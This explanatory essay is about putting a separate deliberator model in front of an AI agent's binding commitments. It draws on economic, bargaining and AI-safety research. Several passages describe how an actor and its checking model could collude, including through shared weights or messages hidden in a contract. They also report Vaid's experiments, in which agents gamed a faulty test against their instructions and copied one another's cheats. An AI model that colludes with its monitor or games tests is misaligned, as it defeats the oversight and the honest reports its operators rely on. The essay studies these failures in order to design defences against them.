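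Tirole also considers tying the supervisor's pay to a later result that depends on the quality of the work. For a purchasing company, that result would be how the contract turns out. It may not be known for years and may depend mostly on the price of steel, so it's weak evidence of whether the verdict was sensible.

A supervisor can also accept a favour in return for not looking. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and finds that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion when the supervisor is likely to learn something with little effort. A deliberator that had agreed not to look would produce perfunctory reasoning, which an auditor could easily mistake for ordinary shallowness. The paper's result suggests making inspection easy, for example by giving the deliberator the important documents instead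 of making it search for them.

### Models that need no bribe

Tirole's fixed wage works because the engineer does not care what happens to the worker. Two language models might not meet this condition, for three reasons.

The agent and the deliberator may share a training signal. If developers reward both models whenever a negotiation ends in a signed contract, they reward the deliberator for approving, which could train it to be lenient even if the two models never coordinate. The cause would be a badly designed incentive rather than collusion, but the company would still sign bad contracts.

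The deliberator and the actor may share aims. The deliberator then has a reason to approve the commitment, and the actor doesn't need to offer it a bribe, in Tirole's terms.

The agent and the deliberating model may share *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Two people who make a secret deal need some way to stop each other from breaking it, but two copies of a model may not, because each can expect the other to reason as it does. If they follow functional decision theory and each knows enough about the other's situation, they could coordinate without exchanging a message.

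### Whether collusion is inevitable

Some people who work on AI safety have concluded that very capable AI systems would always collude, so that using one to check another is pointless. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that this does not follow. In his view, collusion becomes more fragile under these conditions:

- There are many systems, with different histories, knowledge and aims.
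- They can communicate only through a few limited channels.
- Each answers once, and cannot build up a relationship over many rounds.
- They know little about the circumstances they would need to coordinate.
- A single system that refuses to take part can expose or defeat the plan.

Drexler claims only that some arrangements of this kind resist collusion, so describing a group of systems that would collude doesn't refute his claim. He repeats the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he asks what conditions would make collusion a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested system.

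Critics reply that if 20 systems far more intelligent than people would all gain by cooperating, they may find a way to do so that the designers did not foresee, perhaps by predicting one another's decisions without exchanging messages. Other critics point out that copies of the same system have little reason to betray each other, that most large models learn from much the same text, and that designers can hardly isolate systems that work over the internet. Drexler answers that designers should count copies as a single source of information and have different systems do the checking. The disagreement depends partly on how capable the systems are, since some critics accept that weaker ones could fail to cooperate.

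An actor and a deliberator meet only some of Drexler's conditions. They are only two systems, and some people who find his argument convincing for large groups still expect two sufficiently capable systems to collude. But collusion fails if the deliberator refuses to take part, because the gate will not sign a commitment without its approval. Adding more deliberators preserves this advantage only if each one has a veto. If a panel of five decides by majority, three colluding members can approve a commitment.

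The two models also interact repeatedly, because an actor may file hundreds of requests. Designers can come closer to the single round Drexler describes by starting a new deliberator for each request. They can give the two models different aims by rewarding the deliberator for accurate verdicts. Copies of one model don't meet the diversity condition, whatever instructions they receive.

### Cheating that spreads without an agreement

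Agents can also lead one another into misconduct without planning to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. One of the tests for each problem contained a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it broke these instructions to pass the faulty test.

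In most of the experiments, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. When they worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. Most still copied it when the record labelled it as rejected. When the record first showed the cheat as accepted and then added that an audit had reversed the decision, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved just one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

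Vaid offers two explanations for why cheating spreads. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and even a rejected one shows the next agent how to pass the test. A purchasing company could create the second problem by letting its actors read a log of rejected requests. An actor that saw how a colleague had split one large order into several small ones to stay under a price limit might try the same thing, even though the deliberator had rejected it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record stops the spread, which the experiments did not test.

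Warnings worked much better before an approval than after one. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label on the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record marked it as accepted. So one false approval in a shared log could lead to many more bad requests. Designers could keep approved requests out of the log until someone has checked how they turned out.

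It is encouraging that the reviewer caught almost every cheat, even though it ran on the same model as the agents it was checking and could have shared their blind spots. However, the cheats broke an explicit rule, and the evidence was in the code. A same-model deliberator might do equally well at spotting a contract that exceeds the company's two-year limit, but much worse at spotting an index that the supplier can influence.

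All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems that honest work could not pass. Actors that can get good contracts approved honestly have less reason to imitate a bad one.

### How much the remedies help

Using a deliberator from a different developer than the agent's rules out coordination between exact copies, and usually means that the two models were not trained under the same company's reward scheme. It is less reliable against shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Designers should choose the pair by its measured errors rather than by developer.

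Training the deliberator with rewards separate from the agent's removes its direct incentive to approve commitments. Developers can reward it for correct verdicts on cases with known answers, including planted cases. But separate training does little to make errors independent. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim trained two judges from the same starting model and changed only the random seed, the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average of 0.24 between different models. Most companies buy finished models and cannot choose the rewards, though they can leave out instructions that praise the deliberator for closing deals.

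In Sun and colleagues' verification system, the models keep no memory between tasks and share no conversation. They exchange only structured records, and ordinary code checks the format of each one. A gate could limit private communication between the actor and the deliberator in the same way, with the company keeping a copy of everything that passes between them. The actor could still hide messages in the contract, which it helped to write and the deliberator has to read. These limits also wouldn't stop two models from reaching the same bad decision without communicating.

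Clearing the deliberator's memory between decisions may make collusion less likely. Tirole argues that long relationships help people enforce side deals, and suggests that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move officials between posts. In Vaid's results, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. The rate fell to 39% when a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, close to the 32% in a comparison group that had never seen a cheat. But a deliberator without memory cannot learn from its mistakes or notice that one actor keeps making the same bad request. Code can count such patterns without giving the models a shared history.

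If the software picks a deliberator at random from a pool, an actor cannot count on getting a particular one to collude with. But if the software picks again each time the actor resubmits a rejected contract, the actor can keep trying until it gets a lenient deliberator. The gate should record the rejection with the contract and require a real change in its terms before another review. A pool made up of copies of one model provides none of this protection, because the copies would all tend to approve the same contracts.

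An outside auditor who reports to the board and has no stake in the negotiations can examine a random sample of approved contracts, trace which facts each model received, and compare the models' verdicts with what happened later. If the auditor relies on another language model, that model may repeat the original mistake, so the audit should include evidence that no model produced, such as invoices and delivery dates. The company should also replace its auditors from time to time, because long relationships can compromise them. An audit cannot stop a contract that has already been signed, but it can show the company which pairs of models should not review future contracts.

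## Delay and its effect on bargaining

Deliberation takes computing power and time. While the separate model deliberates over a steel contract, for example, the supplier may sell its capacity to another buyer or use the delay to strengthen its own bargaining position. The effect of delay is harder to measure than the computing power used, but for rare, valuable commitments it probably matters more.

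### The cost of running a reviewer

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured running costs for customer-service agents. The agents changed flight bookings or handled shop orders for a simulated customer, under written rules such as checking the customer's identity first. In one version, a model acted alone, and in another, the same model played three roles. A planner chose the next step, an actor proposed an action, and a verifier approved or rejected it. A third version added the written rules to the verifier's instructions. The tests covered 2,970 conversations in total, using two small open-weight models.

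The versions with a verifier made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many model calls as the lone agent and processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The planner accounts for part of that increase. The table compares the lone agent with the third version.

| Model and task | Tokens used | Tasks completed, alone and with verifier | Completed without breaking a rule, alone and with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, flights | 2.8 times | 22.7%, 23.3% | 0%, 0% |
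| GPT-OSS-20B, shop orders | 2.6 times | 21.2%, 21.5% | 0%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, flights | 2.2 times | 28.7%, 25.3% | 0.7%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop orders | 2.0 times | 4.9%, 5.5% | 2.6%, 2.9% |

The agents gained little from the extra expense, even though the verifier caught 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals on shop orders. After a block, the agents rarely found a permitted way to finish, with Sah and colleagues putting the recovery rate between almost zero and 21%. GPT-OSS-20B also invented customer or order numbers in nearly every shop conversation, and a verifier that only reads text has trouble telling them from real ones. Code could check whether each number had appeared in an earlier search result.

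When the verifier rejected an action three times in a row, the software carried out the last proposal anyway. This happened in only 28 conversations, but a gate for binding commitments should never approve one because time or attempts ran out.

The verifier in this study checked every step, whereas a gate checks only acts that are hard to reverse. Suppose a negotiation takes 200 steps and four of them need approval. If a check makes a step 2.8 times as expensive, checking all 200 raises the total cost by 180%, while checking four raises it by 3.6%. Reviewing a contract takes more work than checking one step, but even if each review cost as much as 20 ordinary steps, four reviews would raise the total by only 40%. At ten minutes each, four reviews would take 40 minutes, while 200 would take more than 33 hours.

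### When waiting loses the deal

Even 40 minutes can be too long if another buyer is ready to sign. A simple model shows when review is worth the risk of losing the opportunity. Let

- *p* be the share of the actor's proposals that are bad;
- *V* be the gain from a good commitment, and *L* the loss from a bad one;
- *r* be the share of bad proposals that the deliberator rejects, and *f* the share of good ones;
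- *s* be the chance that the opportunity survives the delay;
- *D* be the cost of being pre-empted, for example because a competitor has taken the supplier's capacity.

Without review, the expected value of a proposal is

(1 − *p*)*V* − *pL*

With review, it is

*s*[(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L*] − (1 − *s*)*D*

The part in square brackets is the gain from good proposals that pass minus the loss from bad ones that pass. The company gets this amount only if the opportunity survives, and otherwise loses *D*.

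Suppose a good contract gains the company $10,000, a bad one costs it $200,000, and being pre-empted costs it $5,000. The deliberator rejects 80% of bad proposals and 5% of good ones. If offers last ten days on average and are equally likely to lapse at any moment, the chance that one is still open after a one-day review is *e*^(−1/10), or 0.905.

When 10% of proposals are bad, signing at once loses 11 on average, while reviewing first gains 3.6. When 1% are bad, signing at once gains 7.9 and reviewing first gains 7.7. The two are equal when about 1.1% of proposals are bad, and the speed of review matters most near that point. With 1% bad proposals, reviewing would be better if it took less than about 20 hours instead of a full day. With 10%, reviewing is better however long it takes, because even certain pre-emption loses only 5.

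In the model, good and bad offers are equally likely to remain open during a review. Competitors may take the good ones first, which would increase the loss from waiting. But a supplier with something to hide has a reason to set a short deadline, so a slow review avoids some bad contracts by missing it.

Whether a deal survives a delay also depends on who else is in the market. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants chose among businesses that sent them proposals. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, which gave fast businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, in the setting where it spread its choices most widely, picked the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A steel supplier whose agent had to wait for approval before making an offer could lose such a customer to a faster competitor with a worse offer.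 These models are now old, but *PriceBench* (2026) still treats this bias as something researchers must rule out before they can say what an AI buyer prefers.

Delay also causes large losses when the gains shrink with each round of talks. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI buyers and sellers in a simulated supply chain closed 98% to 99% of their deals, but took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of one to one and a half. They captured about 95% of the possible gains before accounting for delay and about 66% after. The experiment set how much the gains shrank each round, so a real negotiation could lose much less. Still, the actor may waste more time than the deliberator does.

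### How an approval rule changes the other side's behaviour

The model also assumes that the supplier behaves the same way whether or not there is a review. A supplier that knows about the approval rule may bargain differently, which can help the company.

Schelling describes an agent buying a house for a board that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. A seller who knows this must choose between $16,000 and no sale. Putnam (1988) applied the same reasoning to treaties. A negotiator's *win-set*, in his terms, is the set of deals that the negotiator's own side would ratify. Ratification is a yes-or-no decision, since any amendment reopens the talks. A negotiator with a small win-set can say that a concession would never pass at home, and so may get better terms. But a smaller win-set is also less likely to overlap with the other side's, and without an overlap there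 is no deal that both sides would ratify.

Suppose the steel supplier would accept $700 a tonne or more and the company's deliberator would approve up to $800, so a deal is possible at any price in between. If a stricter policy lowers the ceiling to $740, every remaining deal is a good one for the company, but a ceiling of $690 rules out any deal because it is below the supplier's minimum.

Putnam notes that the other side can counter this tactic by demanding that a negotiator secure room to bargain before the talks begin. A supplier might similarly refuse to talk to an actor with no authority. It may also worry that the actor will agree to something the deliberator then rejects, which Putnam calls *involuntary defection*. An actor whose agreements the deliberator usually approves will therefore find it easier to make deals.

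Research on European negotiations broadly supports Schelling and Putnam. Hug and Koenig (2002) explained the final Amsterdam Treaty better when they accounted for each country's ratification constraints. Meunier attributes the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the constraints on its negotiators. Koenig and Slapin (2004) found that governments did best in treaty talks when they had a hawkish parliament and were moderately divided, while highly divided governments did badly. They found evidence that domestic constraints may be a greater source of power than the right to move first. If the same were true of companies, a strict deliberator could help them more than a fast one. In everyday EU law-making, though, domestic constraints seem to matter much less.

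Laboratory results are mixed. *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter et al., 2000) found that bargaining was substantially less efficient when people negotiated through agents. Chlaß and Miettinen cite an experiment in which sending a delegate helped the sender, provided the other side could see the delegate's incentives. In one version of their own experiment, only the player who received the offer could commit to a minimum share of the 12 euros being divided. In theory that player should have demanded 10, but most demanded about half. The power to commit helped, but much less than the theory predicts.

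A deliberator improves the actor's bargaining position only if the supplier can see the limit and believes that the company won't change it. The supplier may doubt this because a company can rewrite a model's instructions in a minute, whereas a government cannot replace its parliament overnight. The company could ask an outside body to enforce the limit, but that would itself be a binding commitment and would need the same deliberation. The company should also keep the deliberator's real conditions secret, because a supplier that learns the deliberator would approve $800 will ask for $800.

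A supplier that knows about the delay can also use it to commit first. Schelling's buyer gains nothing from limited authority if the seller is already bound to $19,000. Suppose approval takes three days, and on the first day the supplier announces a final price of $790 and promises its other customers a refund if it ever sells for less. The deliberator correctly finds that $790 is better than no contract and approves, so the supplier gets nearly all the gain. A deliberator that approves anything better than walking away will give in to whoever commits first. A policy of sometimes refusing lopsided offers, like the policy Alice overlooked in DiGiovanni's example, would protect the company better, but only if the supplier knew about it beforehand.

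Divided authority protects the actor from some kinds of pressure. Schelling mentions trucks with signs warning that the driver does not control the lock, and bank vaults with time locks. Threatening someone who cannot open the lock is pointless. Similarly, a supplier that demands a signature by midnight gains nothing by pressing an actor that visibly cannot sign, though it can still press the company.

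### Two demands for 60%

Requiring a review on both sides may not prevent the incompatible demands in the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, where two AIs each commit to demanding 60% of a contested resource.

Suppose it takes an hour to verify a commitment, and each AI drops its demand if it learns in time that the other has locked in first. They then collide only if they lock in less than an hour apart. If each locks in at a random moment within the same period of *w* hours, the chance of a collision is

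1 − (1 − 1/*w*)²

If two AIs each commit at a random moment in a two-hour period, the chance that they commit within an hour of each other is 75%. Adding a review of exactly one day to both leaves the chance at 75%, because it delays both commitments equally. If the reviews vary in length, so that the two commitments fall at random within a 24-hour period, the chance drops to about 8%. A longer review therefore helps only if it widens the gap between the commitments. The calculation also assumes that each AI is willing to give way, and a rival that knows this has a reason to commit sooner.

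The group also warns that efforts to prevent harmful commitments could excessively delay useful ones. It studies *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever they had planned to do. For instance, two AIs could each commit to look for a less destructive outcome if their demands conflict, and to accept that outcome if both propose it.

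Some of these commitments may work only if the AI makes them early. An AI with a *surrogate goal* is as willing to give in to a threat against something unimportant as to a threat against what it really values. A rival then has a reason to threaten the unimportant thing, which does less harm if the threat is carried out. The group thinks this arguably works only if the AI adopts the goal before making any other bargaining commitment. A gate that delayed every commitment equally could make the AI adopt the goal too late.

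An approval rule can also fail because nobody is left to approve. The group imagines developers who forbid an AI from changing its values without human permission. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The group suggests an exception when the AI cannot possibly reach a human. But this exception might give an actor a reason to make its approver unreachable, so a company would do better to name a second approver.

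### Three ways to buy time

The parties can sometimes arrange for deliberation to take place when it costs less.

| Method | When the deliberator works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A provisional commitment with a freeze date | Between the announcement and the freeze date | The parties may be able to bind themselves elsewhere |
| A contract with a priced exit | After signing | A cheap exit is a weak commitment |
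| Terms approved in advance | Before the final offer arrives | The terms may not fit what happens |

A freeze date, when a demand becomes binding, gives both sides time to notice a clash. Suppose two AIs use a shared system in which each demand freezes 24 hours after it is announced. One AI announces a demand at noon, and the second, which has not yet heard it, announces an incompatible demand at ten past. Before its own demand freezes, each AI sends the system a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. The second AI's demand freezes later, so its decision can depend on the first AI's. If the second AI chooses to withdraw unless the first does, and the first keeps its demand, the first demand takes effect and the second lapses. The decisions stay sealed because otherwise the AIs would race to prove that they will not back down.

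The system needs reliable records of who announced what and when, and everyone has to use it. An AI may prefer to bind itself irrevocably somewhere else if it can. The first AI has less reason to do this, since its demand freezes first anyway. The second AI could still refuse to withdraw, hoping to frighten the first. The arrangement also rewards whoever announces first, so opening demands may be hasty, even though both sides then have a day to improve on them.

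A company can sign first and deliberate afterwards if the contract lets either side leave by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. An agent can then make an offer based on a rough estimate, do the careful calculation only if the other side accepts, and pay to leave if the contract no longer looks good. A contract could instead list every event that would change the obligations, but such lists become unmanageable, and one side may lie about an event that only it can observe. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proves that contracts with an exit penalty can raise both sides' expected gains and make some deals possible that a fully binding contract would not.

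The delay model shows how much a priced exit could be worth. Suppose the company signs at once, reviews the contract afterwards and pays a fee *K* to leave if the deliberator rejects it. The expected value is

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*V* − *p*(1 − *r*)*L* − *K*[(1 − *p*)*f* + *pr*]

The last part is the fee times the chance of a rejection. With a fee of 5 and the other numbers unchanged, the priced exit does better than either alternative.

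| Share of bad proposals | Sign at once, no review | Review, then sign | Sign, then review with a priced exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −11.0 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 7.9 | 7.7 | 8.7 |

When 10% of proposals are bad, the advantage over reviewing first disappears once the fee exceeds about 7.3. The supplier may also charge more for a contract with an exit, as the battery supplier did. The method works only for acts the company can reverse for a known price, so it would not help with a public threat or a leaked secret.

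Each side may also delay leaving, hoping the other will leave first and pay the penalty. Sandholm and Lesser note that a contract can therefore continue even when both sides would be better off if one of them paid to end it. Their result takes this behaviour into account.

A cheap exit also reduces the bargaining power that a commitment brings. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models commitment as arising from the cost of conceding, so a bargainer who can back down cheaply is hardly committed. In an experiment by Chlaß and Miettinen, players chose how much it would cost them to back down, and their opponents conceded more when the cost was high enough to make the commitment credible. A priced exit is therefore better suited to a company that wants the steel than to one that wants to force the price down.

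**Terms approved in advance** avoid the delay when the supplier's final offer falls within them. For example, the deliberator could approve any steel contract that lasts up to two years, costs up to $740 a tonne, and has no minimum purchase above a stated amount. Code can then compare the final offer with these terms in a fraction of a second. The gate's usual checks still apply, so the approval would lapse if, say, a better rival offer arrived.

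The deliberator has to set the terms before it knows what the supplier will offer. Putnam notes that binding instructions can rule out deals that both sides would have ratified. For example, a supplier might offer $750 with free storage, which could be a better deal than $740 without it. Such an offer should go to a full review instead of being rejected automatically. It may also be wise to keep the limits in the gate, where the actor can't see them, because it might otherwise leak them to the supplier.

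### The dispute over time pressure

Delay can lose a commercial deal, because offers lapse and competitors sign first. It is less clear whether very capable AIs in a commitment race would face any time pressure. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would not. In its account, an AI can still commit first until it reads the other side's commitment, for example by simulating the other AI, so it can think for as long as it likes before then. The only other limit, which is distant, is the point at which the AI has used so much computing power to decide that nobody else can work out what it has committed to.

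Both AIs could still commit to incompatible demands while neither is looking. The essay proposes that each AI should punish an excessive demand in proportion to the excess. Suppose each demands a share *d* of a pie, in percent. Each then destroys whatever the other takes beyond 100 − *d*, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of *d*. If both end up with *x*, then

*x* = (100 − *d*) − ½(*d* − *x*)

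which gives *x* = 200 − 3*d*. If both demand 51%, each gets 47%, so a small conflict does little damage. The same rule would be much harsher on the two AIs that demand 60%. Each would get 20%, and the other 60% of the resource would be wasted. The method therefore depends on the AIs guessing fairly accurately what the other will consider fair.

The essay's author later worried that an AI might find it hard to think about a rival without predicting its commitment, and so lose its freedom before it had finished thinking. The author then found a possibly fatal flaw. An AI could gain by giving way to any rival that had bound itself before knowing whether others would give way. Such a rival did not commit to exploit this willingness, so giving way would not encourage more rivals to do the same. But if AIs reason like this, an agent that commits early, without that knowledge, wins again, and the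 race to commit first may return. The author still thought that proportional punishment might keep small conflicts from becoming disasters.

A commenter offered a different reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing an unfair demand punishes the earlier decision to become inflexible, even if the agent that now makes the demand can no longer change its mind. Agents that expect such refusals have less to gain by making themselves inflexible. The author came to think this explanation might be better than the original, but became less certain that these races end fairly.

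If the essay's original argument holds, a deliberator that writes down its terms before reading the other side's demand can take its time choosing them. If the demand then conflicts with those terms, the deliberator still has to decide whether to keep to them.
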